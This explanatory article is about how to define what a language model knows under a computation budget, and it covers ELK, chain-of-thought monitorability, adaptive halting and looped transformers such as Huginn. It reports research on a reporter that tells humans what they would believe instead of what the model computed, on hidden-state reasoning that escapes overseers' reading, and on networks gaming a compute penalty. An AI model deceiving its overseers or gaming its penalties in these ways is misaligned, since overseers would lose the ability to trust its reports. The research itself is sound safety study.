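# Defining what a model knows when it thinks by hidden iteration instead of written text

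## What it means to know an answer within a limited amount of computation

When researchers say that a language model knows something, they usually have in mind a limit on how much it may compute before answering, such as one run of the network or a few hundred words of written reasoning. The limit matters because a model that gives a wrong answer straight away may give the right one after a longer calculation. For ordinary language models, this limit is easy to state and enforce. Other models think longer by repeating internal computation instead of writing out their reasoning. Neither the single run nor the word count measures how much thinking these models do before answering, so it is unclear what it means to say that they know something.

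### Forward passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all of the most capable models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vectors the layers compute are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, an output step converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from the input to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again.

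A model's depth is its number of layers, usually written L. The designers fix L before training, so a standard transformer uses the same L layers for each token it writes, whether the prompt is "2 + 2 =" or a hard problem in number theory.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters for AI safety because people who read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, can see at least part of how it solves hard problems. Inside a transformer, information flows upwards through the layers and forwards from earlier tokens to later ones, but never downwards. What layer 20 computes at one token can reach layer 5 at the next only through the text, because the token produced at the top of the stack is fed back in at the bottom. A sequence of dependent steps too long for the stack must therefore pass through written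 tokens at some point. On this argument, the chain of thought is the model's working memory for hard problems as well as a commentary on them.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with constant depth and constant numerical precision. If such a model answers directly, it can compute only functions in the class AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, provided that its vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require one step after another, such as composing a long series of permutations. A shallow model was enough when it could write out steps, but without them the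 models needed great depth or failed. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little computational power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so only an experiment can show whether a particular model with, say, 60 layers can do a particular sum in one pass.

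### The diamond and the camera

Researchers want to define what a model knows partly because of a problem in AI safety called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a model has computed or stored internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary security system that guards a diamond.

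The system, the SmartVault, contains a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show later, given what it shows now and a proposed series of actions. A search procedure then picks the actions whose forecast video looks good to human judges. Some of those plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast video would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the picture from a tampered camera without representing the tampering somewhere. Intuitively, the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are Christiano and colleagues'), and the difficulty is getting it to report this.

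An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter has to be trained on easy cases. Two different reporters would score perfectly on these. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when a reporter is needed. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

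We can call the human simulator dishonest only if we can say what the predictor knew. Christiano and colleagues can say this in their test case because they stipulate that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependences. If it forecasts a diamond because a robber will interfere with the camera, the interference has to appear in the probabilities it assigns to those variables. A trained neural network has no such labelled variables, so something else has to take their place. The problem remains open in 2026, and some researchers doubt that it has a solution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat it as a question of honesty, meaning that a system accurately reports its beliefs about the world, and conclude that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible.

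In the SmartVault story, the predictor has already worked out the tampering by the time it forecasts the video. But much of what people would like to count as a model's knowledge consists of answers the model has not reached yet, although it has everything it needs to reach them.

### Why "knows" needs a budget

To ask whether a model knows an answer, we have to specify a budget, the amount of computation allowed before the answer is judged. A capable model has the multiplication table and the rules for carrying, and it can add, but it may well get 4,738 × 6,259 wrong if it must answer at once. Ten short lines are enough to get it right: the problem, the split of 6,259 into 6,000, 200, 50 and 9, four partial products, three running totals and the answer, 29,655,142. What the model has stored is the same in both cases, so whether it knew the product depends on whether the ten lines count.

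Failures of this kind are easy to produce. Models trained by standard fine-tuning got fewer than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*. But a shortage of layers does not explain every such failure. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a model that does multiply without writing its steps. It had learned by implicit chain of thought, a method that starts from written working and gradually removes it. The model had enough layers for the task, but ordinary training had not produced a model that used them successfully. A failure at a small budget may therefore reflect what the model has learned to do with the budget as well as the size of the budget.

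The same pattern appears with facts about people. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included worked examples of such combined questions about other couples, but the two facts about Russ and Hay were in separate documents. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They answered most of the combined questions correctly when they could write out their steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

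To combine two facts in one pass, a model has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If it stores them in the opposite order, it finds the spouse's name too late to use it. To test whether this explained the failures, Balesni and colleagues trained the first kind of fact into the lower layers and the second kind into the layers above. The models still failed. They did succeed without written steps when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of the two was a real fact from the original training. Later models have improved on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions with no written reasoning. What a model can work out in one pass therefore depends on the model and the facts, and changes over time.

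A model can need extra computation to answer a question even when it has stored the fact and has nothing to derive. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking first. Across the models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

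### Knowledge as ranking

So far the test of knowledge has been whether the model gives a correct answer. This test is coarse, because a model may rank a correct answer a close second, give a correct answer by luck, or answer one wording of a question and not another. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a finer test, which checks whether the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

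Their definition starts from a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a question q about it. Next comes a list of plausible answers, some correct ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and some not ("London"). From the list one forms every pair that consists of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer a′. A scoring method S uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the question is then the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

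K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) ÷ (number of all pairs)

The model's knowledge of the fact is the average of K over all the ways of wording the question. The model knows the fact perfectly if K equals 1, meaning that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

How much knowledge we find in a model depends on the scoring method S, and Gekhman and colleagues built their study around this. An external method can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can use hidden states. Theirs was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states from other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal method finds clearly more knowledge than the best external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

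The paper gives a real example from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model was far more likely to write "BMW" than any other candidate, and ranking the answers by that probability put the correct answer first in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised the score to 5. The probe ranked all 8 pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" had not come up once in 1,000 sampled answers.

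Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, internal scoring measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best external scoring. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The 40% figure may not hold more widely, because it comes from one kind of probe, small models and four types of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, since the full procedure requires so much computation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the knowledge behind such gaps may not be confined to the hidden states, and that the right prompt or context might bring it out. On either interpretation, the measured amount of knowledge depends on the method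 of asking.

The definition doesn't mention computation, but it implicitly limits the model to one pass or a little less. The model processes the question together with a candidate answer and writes no reasoning, and the probe reads the hidden state at whichever layer worked best on a separate set of questions. One pass may be enough to recall stored facts about buses, but for 4,738 × 6,259 the model would get a low score, even though it would get a high one if it could write ten lines of working.

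### A template with a budget and a readout

This template for a definition includes both dependences: *a model knows the answer to q at budget b under readout R* if R gets the correct answer from the model's state after the model has used b on q. The readout is the method of extraction, such as the model's own output layer or a trained probe. Getting the correct answer can mean producing it or ranking it above the alternatives, in the sense of Gekhman and colleagues. Many rival definitions would differ in how they specify these terms.

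The experiments above fit the template, and between them they vary both of its terms.

| Question | Budget | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city of a fictional character's spouse (Balesni and colleagues) | Immediate answer | Model's own output | Chance level |
| The same | Written steps | Model's own output | Mostly correct |
| Maker of the Volvo B58 (Gekhman and colleagues) | One pass, no reasoning | Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 pairs in order |
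| The same | One pass, no reasoning | Linear probe on a hidden state | 8 of 8 pairs in order |

The diamond example also fits this definition. The direct translator and the human simulator are two readouts of the same predictor after the same amount of computation, but only the direct translator reports what the predictor computed. The example also shows why R must be restricted. A readout powerful enough to multiply would itself compute 29,655,142 from the hidden states of a model that had only read the two numbers. Gekhman and colleagues kept their probe linear and trained it on other facts, which limits how much of the answer the probe itself can supply.

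A larger computation budget does not always help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. This filler raised the model's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. On the first set, the benefit grew, with small fluctuations, up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined beyond that. A definition therefore has to choose between knowing an answer *at* budget b, which requires that b itself be enough, and knowing it *within* b, which requires only that some budget up to b be enough.

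We still need to choose a unit for the budget b. Most work on language models counts forward passes or written tokens. For a standard transformer, these counts are nearly equal because each written token takes one pass. Counting this way assumes that every pass uses the same amount of computation, that people can read the steps between passes, and that someone outside the model sets the budget.

Passes through a single model are equal in length because its stack of layers is fixed. Passes through different models are only roughly comparable, since a pass through 80 layers can hold more consecutive steps than a pass through 20. Layers also differ from one another, which is why *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures circuit depth, the smallest number of elementary operations in sequence that computes the same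 function. In a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, passes are no longer equal, because the model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, and the number of times can change from one run to the next.

The token is a useful unit for safety because readable steps let an overseer follow what a model did with its budget. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token of an ordinary transformer as a point where people can inspect the computation, with at most one unreadable pass before it. This assumption is weaker than it sounds, because readable text can leave out the computation that matters. When "Let me think." is repeated four hundred times and the answers improve, those words contain none of the computation that improved them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that on hard problems a chain of thought must contain some of the reasoning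 but need not contain all of it. They add that even this guarantee could fail for models that reason in hidden states. A model with continuous thoughts takes a hidden state as its next input instead of a written token, so an overseer can still count its steps but has no text to read.

In the experiments above, the experimenters set the budget. Balesni and colleagues told their models to answer directly, and Calderon and colleagues set the thinking allowance to zero. A model that writes out its reasoning determines when to stop, but an experimenter can count the tokens afterwards or cut the text short and demand an answer. A network can also have a learned halting rule, which determines during the computation how many internal iterations each input gets. The network then computes the budget b itself, so two questions put to it under identical settings may receive very different amounts of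 computation.

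## Adaptive computation time: networks that choose when to stop

Learned halting rules are older than the transformer. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) proposed one for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state vector from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With adaptive computation time (ACT), the network can update its state several times on the same item before producing an output, and it learns during training how many updates to make.

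### The halting unit and the ponder cost

After each update, a halting unit (a small extra output with its own learned weights) computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current state. The network adds up these halting values and stops at the first step where the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. If the threshold were exactly 1, every item would need at least two steps, because a single halting value is always below 1.

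Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running sum is 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and then 1.3, so it passes the 0.99 threshold at step 4 and the network stops there. The first three steps use their halting values as weights. The fourth step's halting value only takes the sum over the threshold, and its weight is the remainder, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to 1.

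The network's output is the weighted average of its outputs at all four steps, and the state it carries forward is the same average of the four states. Suppose the task is to tell odd from even, a positive score means "odd", and the scores at the four steps are −2, −1, 1 and 3. The network then outputs 0.1 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This is a weak "odd", although step 4 alone gives a strong "odd" and steps 1 and 2 give "even". The answer depends on all four steps, so a probe on the state at step 4 would read something other than the averaged state the network used.

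Graves expected the averaging to matter little, because the weight tends to concentrate on one step as training converges. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found otherwise in looped transformers that were trained with such averaging. They ran all eight iterations and gave the output layers the last state instead of the average. The models' prediction loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the difference in loss between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion).

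Nothing so far gives the network a reason to stop, and Graves noted that it would naturally go on for as long as it could. Training therefore adds a charge for time, the ponder cost:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × (N + R)

Here N is the number of steps, R is the remainder, and τ sets how heavily computation is penalized. The experimenter picks τ by hand. In the example, N + R is 4.1. Training cannot lower N gradually because N changes in jumps, but it can shrink R by raising the earlier halting values. If the third value rose from 0.5 to 0.59, the sum would reach 0.99 at step 3 and the network would stop one step sooner.

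Graves also tried penalizing the average number of steps under the halting probabilities, but the networks learned to keep that average barely above one while running for many steps. They set the halting probability just below the threshold at step 1, then to zero for many steps, and stopped late. They also made the final vectors so large that these dominated the vector average despite their tiny weight.

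One of Graves's experiments tested parity. Each input had 64 entries. A random number of them were 1 or −1 and the rest were 0, and the network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. The whole input arrived at once, so a network with a single update could not work through it bit by bit. Graves trained 20 networks at each value of the time penalty τ. Networks without ACT got almost 40% of the answers wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries.

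### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to an early looped transformer. Each token position has its own running sum. When a position halts, the model copies its state unchanged into later iterations, where other positions can still attend to it. The model stops iterating when all positions have halted or it reaches a maximum number of iterations. Words in the same sentence can therefore receive quite different numbers of iterations.

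Dehghani and colleagues tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. Some questions depend on one sentence of the story, while others, such as where the apple was before the bathroom, depend on two or three. The model averaged 2.3 iterations per position on tasks that needed one sentence, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three. In the best of ten training runs on all the tasks together, the average error was 0.29% with halting and 0.47% without it, compared with 22.1% for a standard transformer.

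Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit but changed what its values mean. In PonderNet, the value at a step is the probability of stopping there if the network has not stopped already. The chance of stopping at step 3 is therefore the chance of getting past steps 1 and 2, times the third halting value: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. The same four values give different results under the two methods:

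| Step | Halting value | Weight in ACT | Chance of stopping here in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.126 |

The remaining probability, 0.189, is the chance that PonderNet continues past step 4. In use, the network draws at random after each step whether to stop, and gives the prediction from the step where it stops. During training, it computes a loss for the prediction at every step and averages the losses, whereas ACT averages the predictions and computes one loss. This matters for reading a model's state because PonderNet's training pushes each likely stopping step towards a good answer. Wu and colleagues confirmed this in their looped models, where reading only the last state did not hurt performance when training used a loss at every iteration.

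PonderNet replaces the ponder cost with a penalty for departing from a prior, a preset distribution of stopping times with a chosen average. Banino and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of parity with 96 entries, training on inputs with up to 48 nonzero entries and testing on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right on the test inputs, while ACT performed at chance. PonderNet used about five steps on these inputs, nearly twice as many as on inputs like those in training.

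### Halting rules in 2025 and 2026

Most looped language models still run a fixed number of iterations, according to *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026). *LT2* (2026), for instance, describes how ACT would work in a looped transformer but pretrains with a fixed number of iterations.

Models that do adapt often use a halting unit like PonderNet's but replace the random draw with a threshold, so a token stops once its accumulated stopping probability reaches, say, 90%. The exit gate of the Ouro models works this way. AdaPonderLM learns a gate for each token during pretraining, which saves about 10% of the computation at similar prediction quality. The model in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) also halts each token separately, and it gives the remaining weight to the last iteration, as Graves did. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained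 Language Model* (2026) adds loops to a pretrained model and makes one halting decision for a whole sequence.

Other stopping rules need no trained halting unit. The Huginn model can stop when its predictions barely change from one iteration to the next. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) compares this rule with two based on the hidden state. One stops when the state moves only a little. The other, which the paper proposes, stops when successive movements become nearly alike. The proposed rule matched the quality of Huginn's rule and took less time. The small-movement rule could stop too early, because a state may keep changing direction while moving slowly.

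A halting threshold can greatly change the number of iterations. In the looped models that Wu and colleagues trained on averages, the halting probabilities implied fewer than four of eight iterations per token, yet the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. The paper gives the example of a token with an average stopping time of 3.7 iterations but 18% of its probability on the eighth. Its cumulative halting probability cannot reach the 90% threshold before then, so the token runs for all eight iterations.

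### A budget that depends on the question

With a learned halting rule, the budget b in the template depends on the input, the trained weights, the penalty on computation during training and the halting threshold. A network's answers to two questions may therefore differ because it ran for more iterations on one than on the other.

The time penalty τ had a large effect in Graves's logic task. The network had to apply a chain of one to ten logical operations to a pair of bits, then carry the result over to the next chain. With τ at 0.01 or below, it made almost no errors. With higher penalties, the number of steps fell to one, and the networks behaved like those without ACT, which got about 20% of the sequences wrong. Since the task and the architecture were the same, the higher penalty caused the networks to stop early.

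PonderNet is less sensitive to its prior. When the prior favoured ten steps on parity, the network settled on about three, and it failed only when the prior allowed roughly one. Someone can still change a finished model's budget by adjusting its threshold, without changing its weights.

Processing many sequences together, as servers do, complicates this. Wu and colleagues decoded 32 sequences at once, and each pass continued until every token had stopped. The average token stopped after about three iterations, but the pass ran for 4.4 to 4.7. A token that stopped early kept its prediction but still went through the remaining iterations, and later tokens in its sequence could attend to the results. The computation behind an answer can therefore depend on which other questions the server is handling.

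### Whether stopping is evidence of an answer

If a network takes longer over harder questions, an early stop looks like a sign that it has finished. The step counts in the parity and bAbI experiments fit this reading, as does Graves's addition task, where the most efficient networks used about one more step for each extra digit. Wu and colleagues tested the link by shuffling the iteration counts among tokens, so that an easy token might get the time meant for a hard one. The total computation stayed the same, but predictions got worse, and the model lost about two-fifths of its lead over one that used the same number of iterations for every token. This showed that the stopping points carried information about which tokens needed more time.

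The point at which a network stops carries information about whether more steps would help, which is different from whether its answer is right. A ponder cost penalizes each step, so another step is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction by more than the penalty. It isn't worthwhile when the network already has the answer, or when reaching one would take too many steps or is impossible. Graves found the second case in a network that predicted Wikipedia text character by character. It took no extra steps on ID numbers, which it had no way of predicting. Its predictions there were very uncertain, so an early stop together with a confident prediction is better evidence that the network has the answer than an early stop alone.

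The same gap appears in looped transformers. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. One model with a learned gate stopped after 1.59 of six loops on average and was right 75.4% of the time. Running all six loops raised its accuracy only to 76.1%. Stopping early therefore lost little accuracy, but about a quarter of the answers the gate stopped on were wrong.

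A network can also produce the right answer and fail to stop on it. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. With a learned stopping rule, 39.2% of the answers were correct. Choosing the best iteration for each sum in hindsight raised this to 45.0%, so the rule missed some correct answers, but for most of the failed sums, none of the iterations they checked gave the right answer. When the task was to copy a sequence, hindsight added only 1.9 points to an accuracy of 41.3%, and the model had learned to stop consistently on a computation that was often wrong.

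A late stop doesn't show that the network lacked the answer until then, either. Some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logical operation, the easiest case in the task.

The halting rule affects when answers form, which makes it harder to define what a system knows by its answer at its own stopping point. In a PonderNet-style loss, an iteration with a low stopping probability gets little weight, so training does little to improve its prediction. Popescu and colleagues trained the same architecture with fixed weights on the loops instead of a gate, then stopped it once its top answer was probable enough, and it scored 100% after an average of 1.26 loops. Fitting a new gate to the frozen states of a model trained with a gate did not help, which suggests that the problem was in the states. Halting can also improve what a network learns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting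 the last word of a passage, the Universal Transformer with halting averaged 8.2 steps and had a perplexity of 142 (lower is better), while versions with eight and nine fixed steps had 202 and 239.

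## The Huginn model, whose depth is set when it runs

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which learn when to stop, Huginn has no halting unit, so whoever runs it chooses the number of iterations. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe training this 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens to see whether a looped language model would work at a realistic scale. The same weights can run for 1 iteration or 100, so an experimenter can change the depth of a single forward pass without changing anything else about the model.

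### From text to prediction

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two opening layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into vectors e, one for each token. The next four layers form the core R, which the model applies again and again to a running state s. Two closing layers, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token. With r iterations, the computation is:

e = P(x)

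s₀ = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(s_r)

At 32 iterations, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, only eight of them distinct.

The core receives e at every iteration, along with its own previous state. Geiping and colleagues explain this by analogy with gradient descent, which finds a low point of a function by small repeated steps and needs the data at each step as well as the current guess. A toy rule with single numbers, s_i = ½ s_{i−1} + e, shows the effect of supplying e every time. If e is 3, a state that starts at 0 goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6, while a state that starts at 10 goes to 8, 7, 6.5 and also approaches 6. The rule returns 6 unchanged, so 6 is called a fixed point, and a different e would give a different fixed point. If the rule were s_i = ½ s_{i−1}, with e supplied only as the starting value, the state would approach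 0 whatever the input.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar dependence in untrained 12-layer transformers. When the model received the input at every iteration, the states settled under most ways of normalizing the layers, but none of these was stable without the repeated input. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), which compares looped designs of matched size, found that repeating the input helps models recover information from the prompt but can interfere with quantitative reasoning.

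The random start has a related purpose, which is to make the core's result depend on the text alone. The noise differs each time, so training favours a core that doesn't rely on its starting point. Geiping and colleagues call this path independence. They checked it by running a few tokens from up to five starting states, and each token's state ended in the same place or the same pattern of movement regardless of where it started.

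### Training for an unknown number of iterations

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random for each small batch of text. The draws averaged about 32, but most were lower and a few were much higher. The loss depended only on the prediction after the last iteration, and the number of iterations varied widely, so the model had to learn to produce a usable prediction at many depths.

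Training works backwards through the computation to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the loss, then adjusts the weights. This takes a lot of memory for a long loop, so Geiping and colleagues went back through only the last eight iterations. In a run of 32, the first 24 iterations still shape the state, but training does not trace errors back to them. The prelude still learns, because e enters each of the last eight iterations. But an early iteration gets no direct credit for a partial result that becomes useful twenty iterations later. This kind of training seems more likely to produce a core that improves whatever state it receives than one that carries out a long plan in distinct stages.

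Two attempts at full scale failed before the third succeeded. In the first, the hidden states at all positions of a text became nearly identical. In the second, the core learned to make no use of the state it received, and the model predicted text equally well with 1 iteration and with 32. Geiping and colleagues fixed this by changing how the layers normalize their vectors and by lowering the learning rate. The second failed model could run through 132 layers, as Huginn does, but the extra layers did not improve its predictions. The number of iterations is therefore an upper limit on the serial computation that contributed to a model's answer, and the actual amount may be far smaller.

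### Accuracy at different depths

Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model on standard multiple-choice benchmarks without written reasoning. SciQ tests knowledge of scientific facts, the two ARC sets contain school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on each benchmark.

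| Iterations | Layers applied | SciQ | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn makes nearly all of its gains on SciQ in the first eight iterations. On MMLU it still scores at about chance after eight iterations and reaches 31% only at 16. Its SciQ accuracy falls from 93.9% at 16 iterations to 93.5% at 32, so at least a few questions it answered correctly at 16 iterations were wrong at 32.

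Huginn depends on its loop most in mathematics. It solved none of the school word problems in GSM8K with a single iteration per token, even though it could write out its working. With 32 iterations per token, it solved 42% under lenient scoring. In a separate test, it needed more than 16 iterations to add several two-digit or three-digit numbers with any consistency.

The point where accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of solved examples before each question. Without examples, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations. With one example it improved until about 20, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32. The questions and the weights stayed the same, so they alone don't determine how many iterations are enough.

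Someone who tested Huginn only at one iteration would conclude that it had learned almost nothing from its last 620 billion training tokens. An early version trained on 180 billion tokens scored 34.0% on ARC-Easy and 54.1% on SciQ at one iteration, while the final version, trained on 800 billion, scored 34.9% and 47.1%. At 32 iterations, however, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 53.6% to 69.9% between the two versions.

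More iterations do not make up for facts that the model never stored. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, going from 16 to 32 iterations raised accuracy by 1.2 points, while adding a relevant fact to the prompt raised it by 11. Several ordinary transformers gained about as much from the added fact, so the 11-point gain doesn't show that looping makes a model unusually good at using its context.

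A depth of 132 layers does not by itself make Huginn a strong model. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) leaves out two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MATH500, because Huginn scores near chance on them. Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a fixed-depth model that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10% of the GSM8K problems and the fixed-depth one about 2%. But the looped model used far more computation, and Geiping and colleagues say that a precise comparison would need a fixed-depth model trained with an equal amount of computation.

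### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

Although Huginn has no halting unit, Geiping and colleagues found a stopping rule that works without further training. After each iteration, the coda converts the current state into next-token probabilities, and the rule compares these with the probabilities from the iteration before. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

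D = sum over all tokens v of p_i(v) × log(p_i(v) ÷ p_{i−1}(v))

The model stops iterating and writes a token when D falls below 0.0005. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first has a probability of 60%. If the next iteration raises that probability to 62%, D is about 0.0008 and the model iterates again. If the probability rises only to 61%, D is about 0.0002 and the model stops.

The rule measures only the change from one step to the next, so it can miss a slow trend. If the 60% fell by one point at each step, the rule would stop the loop at 59%, although ten more such steps would make the other token the more likely one.

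Geiping and colleagues applied the rule to the first 50 questions from several MMLU subjects, posed as a conversation. The model stopped relatively early on high school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more iterations on moral scenarios. Early stopping did little harm to performance. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 5.56 with the rule and 5.63 without it, well within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the two settings differed by about one percentage point.

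Mathematics finishes early here even though GSM8K needs many iterations. One possible reason is that the average covers every token of a reply, and much of a written calculation may be easy to predict once it is under way. As with learned halting rules, an early stop does not mean that the prediction is right. A difference of 3.5 iterations between subjects therefore shows how long the predictions kept changing, but not which subject the model knows better.

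Stopping each token separately also makes it harder to say how much computation went into an answer. When a token attends to an earlier one that stopped sooner, it uses the deepest state that the earlier token reached. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from noise, the model stopped one or two iterations sooner on average, because some of the computation for a token had already been done at the token before it.

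### States that settle, orbit or drift

Geiping and colleagues ran the model for 128 iterations and measured the distance from each earlier state to the final one. This distance shrank at different rates for different tokens. In a harmful request whose writer complained of mistreatment at school, it shrank most slowly for the words that described the grievance.

Many states settled at a fixed point, but some kept moving. In a question about a woman who makes a three-egg omelette every morning, the state at the token "3" moved in an orbit. At the token "wrong" in the harmful request, the state drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call this a slider and suggest that the model could use it to count iterations. They saw these patterns in a small number of examples, so their plots cannot show how common each one is.

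Blayney and colleagues counted them across every token in the GSM8K test questions. When Huginn was given only the question, 0.02% of its states failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14% when they added the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. With that prompt, 2.8% of the questions had at least one such token. A rare orbit could still matter if it occurs at a number the answer depends on, as it did in the omelette question.

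The exact percentages depend on settings that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting the trajectories. Their method counts a state as settled if it points in nearly the same direction as its final value for at least 90% of the iterations, so it also counts a small enough orbit as a fixed point.

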